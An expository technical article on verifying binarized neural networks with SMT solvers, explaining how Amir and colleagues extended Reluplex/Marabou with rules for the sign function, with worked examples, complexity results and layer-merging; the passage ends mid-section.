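# Verifying binarized neural networks with SMT solvers: extending Reluplex to the sign function, and the limits of infinity-norm perturbations

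## What is a binarized neural network, and what does verifying one mean?

A neural network is a function that computes in layers. Its input is a list of numbers (for an image classifier, the brightness of each pixel). Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. In a binarized neural network (BNN), the hidden neurons, which are the units between input and output, can only produce −1 or +1. The weights, which multiply the values passed between neurons, usually take only those two values as well. In *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) date these networks to 2015 and say they are typically used on small devices with little memory and power, such as delivery drones.

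Verifying a network means determining whether any input in a given set leads to an unwanted output. Running the network on examples cannot settle this, because the set is usually infinite or far too large to test in full.

### The binary block

Most BNNs repeat one unit, the binary block. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as three layers. The weighted sum layer multiplies each incoming value by −1 or +1, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The batch normalization layer then rescales and shifts each sum. Its constants come from averages over the training data and are fixed once training ends, so in the finished network this layer only multiplies and adds. Finally, the sign layer applies the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number and +1 otherwise. The input to the sign function is the neuron's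 pre-activation. The neuron is in its negative phase if the pre-activation is negative and in its positive phase otherwise.

Amir and colleagues give a toy network small enough to compute by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes the weighted sum x₁ − x₂ + 1. Batch normalization multiplies the sum by 0.5, the sign function is applied, and an output layer doubles the result. For the input (−1, 3), the sum is −1 − 3 + 1 = −3, normalization makes it −1.5, the sign is −1, and the output is −2. For (1, 0), the same steps give 2, 1, +1, and an output of 2. The network has no other possible outputs, so a small change in input can switch it from one to the other. At (1, 2), the sign function's input is exactly 0, which it maps to +1, and moving to (1, 2.001) changes the network's output from 2 to −2.

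Papers define the function differently at zero. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses outputs of 0 and 1 and maps zero to 0, while *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) leaves the function undefined at zero.

With all the constants written out, as Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues write them, one neuron computes

sign( γ · (w·x + b − μ) / √(σ² + c) − β )

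where w·x is the weighted sum, b the bias, μ and σ² the mean and variance that batch normalization uses, γ and β two further trained numbers, and c a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This looks worse than it is. If γ is positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when w·x is at least μ − b + β√(σ² + c)/γ, and if γ is negative the inequality turns round. So a neuron in a binary block compares a signed sum with a fixed threshold. In the toy network the test is whether x₁ − x₂ is at least −1.

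### Why people build them, and how binary they are

Binarizing a neural network saves memory and computation. Each binary weight takes up one bit instead of the 32 bits of a conventional weight. When a block's inputs are also −1 or +1, each product in the weighted sum is +1 if the input and weight agree and −1 if they differ, so a processor can compare bits and count the matches instead of multiplying.

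BNNs are often described as using 32 times less memory and running 58 times faster, figures that come from *XNOR-Net* by Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016). They measured the speedup for one convolution (a layer that slides the same small grid of weights across an image) on an ordinary processor, and left out the time for allocating and accessing memory. Whole networks speed up less. On a Galaxy S21+ phone, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BD-Net*, timed a single convolution at 21.03 milliseconds in full precision and 2.60 when binarized, about eight times faster. The image classifier ResNet-18 went from 91.18 to 16.76 milliseconds, a little over five times faster. Measured memory savings are closer to the quoted figure. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, report a traffic-sign classifier of 225.67 KiB whose 32-bit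 equivalent takes 6,932.48 KiB, about 31 times as much.

Binarizing a network reduces its accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2016 binarized ResNet-18 labelled 51.2% of images correctly, compared with 69.3% for the full-precision original. Later designs have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues list a binarized ResNet at 67.6%.

Few of these networks are fully binary. Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *PiC-BNN* that typical BNNs still run batch normalization and the output layer, and sometimes the input layer, in full precision. Rastegari and colleagues did not binarize the first and last layers because doing so saves little time. Postovan and Erașcu never binarize the input to the first block because doing so drastically reduces accuracy.

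Verification relies mostly on a simpler distinction, between strictly and partially binarized networks. Amir and colleagues call a network strictly binarized if it consists only of binary blocks and an output layer. It is partially binarized if it also contains other kinds of layer, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in a group. The distinction matters because only strictly binarized networks translate fairly directly into Boolean logic. Amir and colleagues use the term a little loosely, since the network they describe as strictly binarized has no sign layer in its first block. They left it out to improve accuracy.

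### Queries and verdicts

A verification query has two conditions. P describes the inputs under consideration, and Q describes an output that would count as a failure. The solver checks whether some input x satisfies P while the network's output on x satisfies Q. If such an input exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample and the verdict is SAT ("satisfiable"), which is the bad result because Q describes a failure. If none exists, the verdict is UNSAT.

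The toy network can illustrate both UNSAT and SAT. Let P require that x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and let Q require that the output is negative. The smallest possible weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the neuron stays in its positive phase, the output is always 2, and the verdict is UNSAT. If P instead allows x₂ to go up to 3, the input (1, 3) gives a sum of −1 and an output of −2, so the verdict is SAT, with (1, 3) as a counterexample.

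*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a more serious example, taken from work on a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. If an intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than one's own, the network's score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500. (The network chooses the action with the lowest score.) This property states what should happen, so to turn it into a query, we negate the second half. P keeps the conditions on distance and speed, and Q becomes "the score is 1,500 or more". Both conditions are linear inequalities joined by "and". Amir and colleagues restrict P and Q to that form, as most of the literature does, and the restriction on P matters a good deal.

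*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if all its counterexamples are genuine and all its proofs valid, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. Many fast verifiers give up completeness. They replace the network with a relaxation, a set of constraints that is easier to solve and allows every behaviour of the network, along with some the network doesn't have. If the relaxation allows no failure, the network has none. If it does allow one, the failure may not occur in the real network, and the verifier can then only report that the result is unknown. Complete verifiers can take too long to be practical, and a run that hits its time limit gives no verdict.

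### What the solvers decide

A linear program is a list of linear inequalities over real-valued variables, together with a linear quantity to minimise. Solving it means finding values that satisfy every inequality and make that quantity as small as possible, or showing that no values satisfy them all. Known algorithms do this in time polynomial in the program's size. A linear program can express weighted sums and batch normalization. It can also express a sign neuron whose phase is known. In the positive phase, for example, a neuron with pre-activation b and output f becomes the constraints b ≥ 0 and f = 1. A neuron whose phase is still open must satisfy either the constraints for the positive phase or those for the negative phase. A linear program cannot express this choice, because all its inequalities must hold together.

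A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are only true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether it is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment makes the whole formula true. In Albarghouthi's examples, "(p or q) and (not p or r)" is satisfiable, for instance with p and r true and q false, while "(p or q) and not p and not q" is unsatisfiable. No known algorithm is fast on every such formula, although modern solvers handle many very large ones. Real numbers must be encoded as bits before they can appear in the formula. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, avoid this step by using networks whose inputs are already bits, so that every neuron compares a count with a whole-number threshold.

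An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") allows both. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a SAT solver combined with specialised procedures for other theories, such as linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Its formulas can contain statements like "x + y ≤ 0 or x > 100", and a sign neuron fits in one line:

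(b ≥ 0 and f = 1) or (b < 0 and f = −1)

The solver can pick one side of the "or", check whether the resulting inequalities are consistent, and try the other side if they are not. A case split divides a query in this way, by fixing one neuron's phase first one way and then the other. With n sign neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, so trying them all is practical only for the smallest networks. Reluplex, the ReLU solver that Amir and colleagues extended, is an SMT solver of this kind.

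### Robustness, and the shape of the input set

Researchers most often use these solvers to check local robustness. Postovan and Erașcu define a network as locally robust at an input x, for a radius r, if every input within distance r of x gets the same label as x. Because the property is local, a proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't guarantee robustness for another. The definition also doesn't require the label to be right, which is why Amir and colleagues start from images that their networks classify correctly.

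In the robustness query, P requires the changed input to lie within the radius, and Q requires some rival label to score at least as high as the original. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues take one rival at a time and check whether the original label's score stays above the rival's. With ten labels, a proof of robustness has to rule out all nine rivals.

Everything then hangs on what "distance" means. Write d₁, …, dₙ for the change in each of the n coordinates, for instance in each pixel. Three measures of the total change are common:

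- ℓ∞ norm: the largest of |d₁|, …, |dₙ|
- ℓ1 norm: |d₁| + … + |dₙ|
- ℓ2 norm: √(d₁² + … + dₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance

Suppose an image has two pixels, and one changes by 0.3 and the other by 0.4. The change has size 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.7 in the ℓ1 norm. With a radius of 0.45, the changed image counts as nearby only under the ℓ∞ norm.

The set of all inputs within distance r of the original input is called a ball, whatever its shape. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2r parallel to the axes. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond whose corners lie on the two axes through the original input, at distance r from it, and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. In more dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a box in which each pixel may change by up to r in either direction, regardless of the other pixels. Albarghouthi's example for handwritten digits uses such a box,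 with 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and a change of at most 0.1 in each. Two linear inequalities per pixel describe the box completely, which suits a solver that needs P in linear form. No finite list of linear inequalities describes the disc exactly, because its edge is curved.

Verification also depends on which points inside the ball count as inputs. A continuous input may take any real value in its range, while a quantised input may take only values on a finite grid, as in an ordinary image file, which stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, those values lie 1/255 apart, so a radius of 0.1 leaves a pixel at most 51 possible values. When each input value is a single bit, an ℓ∞ radius below 1 permits no change and a radius of 1 permits every possible input. Yang, Tan and colleagues therefore measure distance by the number of flipped bits, which for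 zeros and ones is the same as the ℓ1 norm.

To handle a given robustness query, a solver must therefore meet two separate requirements. It must reason correctly about the sign function, with its two flat phases and the jump between them, and it must accept the set of inputs that P describes, whether that set is a box or a disc, continuous or a grid. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues criticize earlier SAT- and SMT-based BNN verifiers, including that of Amir and colleagues, on the second requirement. They write that these tools either cannot take continuous inputs or handle only ℓ∞ perturbations.

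## How does Reluplex work, and what changed to admit the sign function?

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with Simplex", is an algorithm that answers verification queries about ReLU networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built it by extending Simplex, a standard method for solving linear programs. General SMT solvers can also handle these queries, because a ReLU neuron, like a sign neuron, is an "or" between two linear cases, but they may have to try too many cases. Katz and colleagues tested four such solvers on eight simple queries, all satisfiable, about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. With four hours per query, two solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, quickly answered the three queries it could settle without case splits and ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex answered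 all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

Reluplex does better because it delays splitting. It keeps a provisional value for every neuron, repairs the constraints that these values violate, and splits on a neuron only when its constraint is repeatedly violated. Amir and colleagues kept this scheme and added rules for the sign function.

### Repairing the linear constraints

Reluplex has a variable for each input, weighted sum, activation function output and final score in the network. The assignment gives each variable its current value. Every variable has a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite. The conditions P and Q set bounds on inputs and outputs, and the weighted sums supply equations between the variables.

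Simplex lets an assignment violate bounds temporarily, but never equations. To turn a violated constraint into a violated bound, it gives each constraint an auxiliary variable. For the constraint y = 2f, the auxiliary variable is a = y − 2f, whose lower and upper bounds are both 0. If y is −2 and f is 1, then a is −4, which is outside its bounds, but the equation that defines a still holds. The search can therefore start with every variable at 0, which satisfies all such equations for any network.

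From there, Simplex moves variables into their bounds. At any moment, some variables are "basic", meaning that an equation expresses each of them in terms of the non-basic variables. Simplex can directly change only the non-basic variables, and the values of the basic variables then follow from their equations. If a basic variable lies outside its bounds, Simplex performs a pivot. It chooses a non-basic variable whose bounds let it move in the required direction and solves the equation for that variable, so that the two swap roles. It then sets the variable that was out of bounds to an allowed value. If this pushes another variable out of bounds, Simplex corrects that one next.

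Simplex stops with a solution when every variable lies within its bounds. It stops with UNSAT when a basic variable lies outside its bounds and no variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to bring it back. For example, suppose s = u + v must be at least 3, while u and v are both at their upper bound of 1. Neither can increase, so s cannot rise above 2 and the answer is UNSAT. Katz and colleagues call this the Failure rule, and the UNSAT verdicts described below all come from it.

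### Repairing ReLUs, and splitting late

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU neuron by two variables. The backward-facing variable b holds the pre-activation and connects the neuron to the previous layer. The forward-facing variable f holds the output and connects the neuron to the next layer. Simplex treats b and f as unrelated. The constraint f = max(0, b) is separate from the linear equations, and the assignment may temporarily violate it, just as it may violate a bound.

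Amir and colleagues restate the rules for these pairs in simplified form:

- **ReluCorrect_b** applies when f ≠ max(0, b) and f is not negative. It sets b to the value of f.
- **ReluCorrect_f** applies when f ≠ max(0, b). It sets f to max(0, b).
- **ReluSplit** divides the query in two. One branch requires b ≤ 0 and f = 0. The other requires b ≥ 0 and adds the equation f = b.
- **Success** returns SAT when all variables lie within their bounds and every ReLU pair satisfies f = max(0, b).

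In the 2017 paper, the two repair rules are called Update_b and Update_f, and a further rule, PivotForRelu, makes b or f non-basic so that a repair can change it. In both versions, the solver first brings every variable within its bounds, then repairs a broken ReLU pair, then fixes any bounds that the repair violated.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y. The pre-activations are b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and the output is y = f₁ + f₂. The query asks whether x can lie between 0 and 1 while y lies between 0.5 and 1. (They describe the network as returning its input unchanged. With these equations it returns the absolute value, which comes to the same thing for the inputs in the query.)

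| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| ReluCorrect_b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

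Only the fourth row uses a ReLU rule, ReluCorrect_b. The other changes are ordinary Simplex steps. The search starts from a requirement on the output and works back to an input that meets it, using ReluCorrect_b to carry the requirement back through the neuron. It ends with the verdict SAT and the input 0.5, without splitting on either neuron.

Repairs don't always finish like this, because two constraints can undo each other's repairs indefinitely. The solver therefore needs a limit on repairs, after which it splits. Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU pair once it had been repaired 5 times, a threshold that worked well in their experiments. Most neurons never reached it. For each property they checked on the collision-avoidance networks, they averaged the depth of nested splits across the networks involved. The largest average was 69, in networks with 300 ReLU neurons. This is partly because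 bound tightening often fixes a neuron's phase without a split.

### The sign rules

Amir and colleagues built their extension into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Marabou 2.0* that Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex with its own Simplex engine. The 2017 Reluplex program had relied on a modified version of GLPK, an open-source linear programming solver. At first, Marabou supported only ReLU and max constraints.

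Like a ReLU neuron, a sign neuron is represented by a pair of variables (b, f), here with the constraint f = sign(b). At the start, b has no bounds, and f has a lower bound of −1 and an upper bound of 1. These bounds allow values that no sign neuron can output, such as f = 0.3. Simplex can only keep a variable within an interval, and any interval that contains both −1 and 1 also contains every value between them, so the sign rules have to exclude those values.

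Sometimes the bounds alone determine a neuron's phase. The neuron is in its positive phase if the solver derives b ≥ 0 or f > −1. Even a lower bound of −0.9 on f is enough, because f must then be 1. The solver can then replace the sign constraint with two linear ones, b ≥ 0 and f = 1. Similarly, b < 0 or f < 1 puts the neuron in its negative phase, and the linear constraints are b < 0 and f = −1. Until the solver derives one of these bounds, the phase remains undetermined and the following rules apply.

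- **SignCorrect−**: if b is currently negative and f is not −1, set f to −1.
- **SignCorrect+**: if b is currently 0 or more and f is not 1, set f to 1.
- **SignSplit**: divide the query in two. In the negative branch, lower the upper bound of b to −ε and set both bounds of f to −1. In the positive branch, raise the lower bound of b to 0 and set both bounds of f to 1.
- **Success**: return SAT if every variable lies within its bounds, every sign pair satisfies f = sign(b) and every ReLU pair satisfies f = max(0, b).

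SignSplit never loosens a bound. For example, if b already has an upper bound of −4, the negative branch keeps that bound instead of the weaker −ε.

The rule uses a small positive constant ε because the negative phase is b < 0, and this version of Simplex allows only non-strict bounds (≤ or ≥). The strict inequality is therefore replaced with b ≤ −ε. ReLU needs no such constant because both of its cases give f = 0 at b = 0, so the point can belong to either branch. The sign function's two phases must be kept apart because one gives −1 and the other gives 1. Amir and colleagues say that ε should reflect the desired precision, and their correctness claim assumes that it is small enough.

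A sign split is simpler than a ReLU split in that both branches of SignSplit only change bounds, because the output is constant in each phase. The active branch of ReluSplit, as Amir and colleagues define it, adds the equation f = b. According to Wu and colleagues, adding an equation during a search is slow because the solver has to recompute its whole system of equations. They later rewrote Marabou so that all splits, including those on ReLUs, only change bounds. By their measurements, this cut the running time of the Simplex engine by more than half.

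### A query in three assignments

Amir and colleagues illustrate the rules on the toy network from the previous section, where b = (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, f is the sign of b, and the output is y = 2f. P requires x₁ to be between 1 and 2 and x₂ to be between −1 and 1, and Q requires y ≤ 5. Since the network can only output −2 or 2, Q holds for every allowed input, and the query is useful only as a demonstration.

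| Assignment | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | b | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The solver begins with the linear constraints alone and finds assignment 1. All the equations hold, since the sum is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, half of it is 1, and y is twice f. All the bounds hold too, but the sign constraint fails because b is 1 and f is −1. Since b is not negative, SignCorrect+ applies and changes f to 1, which gives assignment 2.

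The sign constraint now holds, but the linear constraint y = 2f fails because y is still −2. The solver then uses its linear rules to raise y to 2. All the constraints hold in assignment 3, so the Success rule applies and the solver returns SAT with the input (1, 0), after one sign repair and no splits.

### Why the sign rules repair only the output

The ReLU rules can repair a pair by changing either b or f, whereas the sign rules change only f. Amir and colleagues don't argue for this choice, but the shape of the sign function makes it natural. For both functions, b determines f. A positive ReLU output also determines b, which must equal f. But a sign output of 1 is compatible with every b from 0 upwards, and a provisional f of 0.3 is compatible with no b, so changing b alone couldn't repair that pair.

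This is a reason for the choice, but it doesn't rule out the alternative. A ReLU output of 0 is also compatible with every pre-activation of 0 or less, and ReluCorrect_b picks 0. A sign rule could similarly move b to the nearest value on the correct side, 0 for the positive phase or −ε for the negative one. Omitting such a rule cannot produce a wrong verdict, but it means that repair cannot carry a requirement on the output back through a sign neuron the way it did through the ReLU neuron in the example from Katz and colleagues.

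The two toy queries from the previous section both require a negative output, which we can write as y ≤ 0. The narrow query, with x₂ between −1 and 1, is UNSAT, and the wide query, which lets x₂ go up to 3, is SAT.

Suppose the solver starts both queries from assignment 1, where b is 1, f is −1 and y is −2. The linear constraints hold, but the sign constraint doesn't, so SignCorrect+ sets f to 1. Now y = 2f would require y to be 2, which breaks the bound y ≤ 0. To restore the linear constraints, Simplex has to lower f to 0 or below. That breaks the sign constraint again, so SignCorrect+ sets f back to 1, and the cycle repeats. Throughout, b stays at 1 because the only equation involved links y to f. The repairs repeat identically on both queries, although only one has a counterexample.

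SignSplit breaks the circle. In the positive branch f is 1, so y would have to be 2, and Simplex reports failure for both queries. In the negative branch b must be at most −ε. For the narrow query this is impossible, since b is always at least 0.5. Both branches have failed, and the verdict is UNSAT. For the wide query, the new bound on b forces Simplex to change the inputs. If ε is 0.001, it can raise x₂ to 2.002, which makes b equal to −0.001. All constraints then hold, and the solver returns SAT with the input (1, 2.002). The split has done the work that a backward repair does for a ReLU neuron. (The real solver would settle the narrow query earlier, because simple bound tightening shows that b is at least 0.5 before any search begins.)

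A sign network therefore seems likely to need more of its splits than a comparable ReLU network, at least when the solver uses only these rules. Amir and colleagues didn't measure this separately.

### Why splitting every neuron ends the search

Repairs can cycle, so the solver relies on SignSplit to guarantee that it finishes. Once the solver has split on a neuron, the neuron's output f is constant in each branch, and its input b is bounded to the matching side of zero. Any assignment within those bounds satisfies the sign constraint, so the neuron never needs another repair in that branch.

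If the solver first splits on all n sign neurons, it produces 2ⁿ branches, each of which is an ordinary linear program. Simplex can decide in a finite number of steps whether each branch has a solution, provided its pivot rule prevents cycling. A solution to any branch is a counterexample, and if no branch has a solution, the query is UNSAT.

This strategy is infeasible in practice. The handwritten-digit network that Amir and colleagues verified has 170 sign neurons, in three layers of 50 and two of 10, so splitting on all of them would give 2¹⁷⁰ cases, or about 1.5 × 10⁵¹. The strategy does prove that a finite search always exists. Katz and colleagues' strategy, which repairs first and splits after a set number of repairs, is also guaranteed to terminate. Each neuron can be repaired only a limited number of times before a split removes the need for further repairs, no branch can contain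 more than n splits, and Simplex terminates between repairs. The search tree is therefore finite, and usually far smaller than the full one.

It is easy to see that a SAT verdict is correct, because the Success rule applies only when every constraint holds. For UNSAT verdicts, Katz and colleagues prove that the rules never lose a real solution, meaning an input that satisfies the query, together with the values the network computes from it.

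- Pivots rewrite the equations in an equivalent form, so those values still satisfy them.
- Repairs change the solver's provisional assignment, but leave the equations and bounds as they were.
- A split changes the bounds, but the real values lie within the bounds of at least one branch.

Some branch therefore always contains the real solution, and the Failure rule cannot apply there. A poor repair can waste time, but it can't make the solver return UNSAT for a satisfiable query. Amir and colleagues omit their proof for the sign rules because it closely follows this one. The split needs more care because a pre-activation between −ε and 0 belongs to neither branch, which is why they require ε to be small enough.

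No set of rules is likely to remove the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every query would also be fast on every Boolean formula. Their proof builds a network out of a formula. If three inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One ReLU neuron can thus compute an "or" of three variables. "Not q" is just 1 − q. To join n such clauses with "and", the network adds up their results, and the query asks whether the total can be n. An input that achieves this total is an assignment that makes the formula true.

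A sign neuron computes the same "or" even more directly. If each of the three inputs is −1 or +1, their sum is −3, −1, 1 or 3. Adding a bias of 2 makes it −1, 1, 3 or 5, so the sign function returns −1 only when all three inputs are −1. A weight of −1 negates an input. Binarized networks therefore need less computation to run but can still express hard logical problems.

### Sign, ReLU and max-pooling in one network

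Earlier methods for verifying BNNs translated the whole network into a Boolean formula, which suits only strictly binarized networks. Boolean variables can't represent the output of a ReLU layer, which can be any non-negative real number. Amir and colleagues describe their method as the first to verify BNNs that are not strictly binarized.

Amir and colleagues could support networks that mix sign and ReLU neurons without designing a separate method, because Reluplex handles each kind of constraint on its own. The sign rules apply only to sign pairs and the ReLU rules only to ReLU pairs, and the two interact through the linear equations they share. If repairing a sign neuron changes the input to a ReLU neuron in the next layer, Simplex and the ReLU rules handle any resulting violations. The linear rules and the existing ReLU rules stayed the same, except for the Success rule, which now also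 checks the sign pairs.

Max-pooling fits into the same scheme. A neuron with output y = max(x₁, x₂) has two linear cases, either y = x₁ and x₁ ≥ x₂, or y = x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁. Wu and colleagues show how Marabou turns these into changes of bounds. It introduces a₁ = y − x₁ and a₂ = y − x₂ and requires both to be at least 0, which makes y at least as large as either input. A split then adds a₁ ≤ 0 in one branch, so that y = x₁, and a₂ ≤ 0 in the other, so that y = x₂. With more inputs, there is one branch for each input that might be the largest.

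The order of the layers determines how useful this generality is. In the XNOR-Net design that Amir and colleagues verified, each block applies the sign function, then a convolution, then max-pooling. The pooling layer therefore compares weighted sums, which can take many values, and the next sign layer reduces the largest of them to a single bit. If the pooling layer received only −1s and +1s, it would compute an "or", which a Boolean method could handle easily. Marabou represents the sign and pooling layers as separate lists of constraints over the same real-valued variables.

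Marabou's code has the same modular structure. Each kind of piecewise-linear constraint has its own class, and all these classes offer the same operations, so the main search does not need separate code for each function. Amir and colleagues added a class called SignConstraint for the sign function. Its operations check whether the current assignment satisfies the constraint, list the changes that would repair a violation, and derive tighter bounds. By version 2.0, Marabou supported more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint, including absolute value, rounding and clipping.

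### What Marabou runs now

Marabou still supports the sign function, but by default it no longer repairs constraints in the way described above. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) replaced the local repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI. A Reluplex repair fixes one neuron without accounting for the violations this may cause at others. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the activation functions, giving a total that is 0 only if all of them are satisfied. It then searches for an assignment that minimizes this total, choosing some steps at random and using a relaxation of the network to keep the linear constraints satisfied. If the total reaches 0, the assignment is a counterexample.

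Wu and colleagues report in *Marabou 2.0* that DeepSoI consistently outperformed the Reluplex procedure in their experiments, and that they implemented DeepSoI for all the piecewise-linear functions the tool supports, including sign. In the circular example above, such a procedure could at least detect that no choice of f reduces the total to 0 while b stays at 1.

Marabou still uses case splits after this change. Isac's tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (July 2026) presents the basic method as a loop that finds an assignment satisfying the linear constraints, checks the activation functions, and splits if any of them fails. The tutorial still lists a command for adding sign constraints next to the one for ReLUs. So a default run of Marabou on a BNN today still divides the query by fixing a neuron's phase and returns UNSAT only when every branch has failed, although it does not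 use SignCorrect− and SignCorrect+.

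## How does the solver avoid trying every combination of signs?

A network with n sign neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and the solver halves the number it might have to try each time it settles a neuron's phase without a split. Amir and colleagues added four techniques that reduce the number of splits or the computation each split takes: one merges layers, two compute tighter bounds, and one chooses which neuron to split on. No technique of this kind is likely to help on every query, because the problem itself is hard.

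### How hard is exact verification?

Katz and colleagues' theorem that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete still stands, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. To show that a problem belongs to NP, one needs a witness for every satisfiable query, short enough to write down and check in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself, without showing that its coordinates never need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the phases instead. A list of phases takes one bit per ReLU neuron, and with every phase fixed, a linear program decides whether some input fits. (A follow-up, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplied the missing bound on the size of the input.)

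This proof also shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Without such a limit, Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer and a single output.

The second gap concerned inputs that must act as Boolean variables although they can take any real value between 0 and 1. For each input x, Sälzer and Lange add a small subnetwork that computes

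max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

This is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 excludes all values in between. A sign network doesn't need such a subnetwork, because a first layer of sign neurons turns any real input into −1 or +1.

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves NP-completeness for networks of sign neurons whose inputs are −1 or +1. The proof builds each "or" from one neuron, as in the previous section, and joins m clauses with a neuron that computes sign(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)). The pre-activation is 1 if every clause gives +1, and one failed clause lowers it to −1.

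Papers on quantised networks, which store their numbers in a few bits, often cite a stronger result. Amir and colleagues, for example, state without qualification that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

The theorem, from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021), covers less than citations of it usually suggest. Its output condition Q is a formula in a bit-vector logic, which can apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings of bits, position by position. The number of bits per value is part of the problem's input and is written in binary, so twenty binary digits are enough to specify values a million bits long. The proof relies on both features. It starts from Boolean formulas with "for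 all" and "there exists", packs a variable's whole truth table into one very long value, and uses Q to check every row of the table at once.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this logic expresses more than the linear inequalities common in practice. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer work out the other cases for ReLU networks and complain of "widespread misunderstanding" about the theorem.

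| Arithmetic of the network | P and Q linear | P and Q in bit-vector logic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Bit-width supplied separately, in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty in the last cell to the quantised network, because satisfiability of their bit-vector formulas is only in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specifications. In the table, the extra difficulty appears only when bit-vector conditions are combined with a bit-width supplied in binary. Amir and colleagues' queries have linear conditions and a fixed network, so the PSPACE result gives no reason to think they are harder than ReLU queries.

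### Merging layers

A small network that Amir and colleagues use to illustrate their relaxation can also show what the other devices do. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two sign neurons, with pre-activations

b₁ = 3x + 1 and b₂ = −4x + 2

The output is y = f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the signs of b₁ and b₂. Suppose the query asks whether y can be −0.5 or less. The first neuron is negative only when x is below −1/3, and the second only when x is above 1/2. No x meets both conditions, so y is always 0 or 2 and the verdict should be UNSAT. The solver needs to find this out without trying all four combinations of phases.

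A real BNN would compute these pre-activations in two steps. Binary weights could give the sums s₁ = x and s₂ = −x, which batch normalization would turn into b₁ = 3s₁ + 1 and b₂ = 4s₂ + 2. A direct encoding has a variable and an equation for each of these four quantities. Substituting the first step into the second leaves only the variables and equations for b₁ and b₂.

The same substitution works for any two consecutive weighted sum layers. If the layers compute W₂(W₁x + B₁) + B₂, where the W's are matrices of weights and the B's are lists of biases, the solver can replace them with one layer W₃x + B₃, where

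W₃ = W₂W₁ and B₃ = W₂B₁ + B₂

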